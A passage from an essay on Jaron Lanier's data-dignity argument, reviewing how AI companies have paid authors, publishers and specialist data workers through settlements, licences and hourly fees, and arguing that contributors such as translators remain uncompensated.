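These findings fit Lanier's prediction, but they fit the buggy-whip story he rejected just as well, since any cheaper substitute would have taken work from translators. Translators, however, helped make their substitute, which gives them a claim to payment that buggy-whip makers never had against car manufacturers.

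### Who has been paid

AI companies have begun to pay some of the people whose work they used. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. The total was less than 1% of the $183 billion at which investors valued the company that month. The payment was for pirated copies that Anthropic had downloaded, rather than for training. A judge had ruled that Anthropic had no right to keep those copies, but that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.

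Other companies have bought licences. In 2024 OpenAI signed an agreement with the newspaper owner News Corp, reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. The publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a book to let an AI company train on their work for three years. Lanier had hoped that reporters would get paid whenever a chatbot relied on their work. These agreements instead pay a fixed price, often to a publisher, and nobody measures how much any author influenced an answer.

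Lanier's prediction that people would find work making new data has come closer to being true. The start-up Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to help train AI models, said in October 2025 that it was paying them a total of more than $1.5 million a day. *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026) reports Lanier's reminder that data "doesn't come from angels", and these companies evidently recognize that people make it. But the specialists earn an hourly fee and get no credit or further payment when a model uses their contributions, so this isn't data dignity either.

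Lanier was therefore largely right about who would profit, and his point does not depend on calling AI a myth. Even if a program can do things that none of its sources could do, its owner may have built it from work that nobody paid for. So far, payments have gone mainly to people who have something a company must ask for or fears being sued over. The Anthropic settlement covered only books with a registered American copyright. A translator whose version of an instruction manual ended up in the training data has no such claim.
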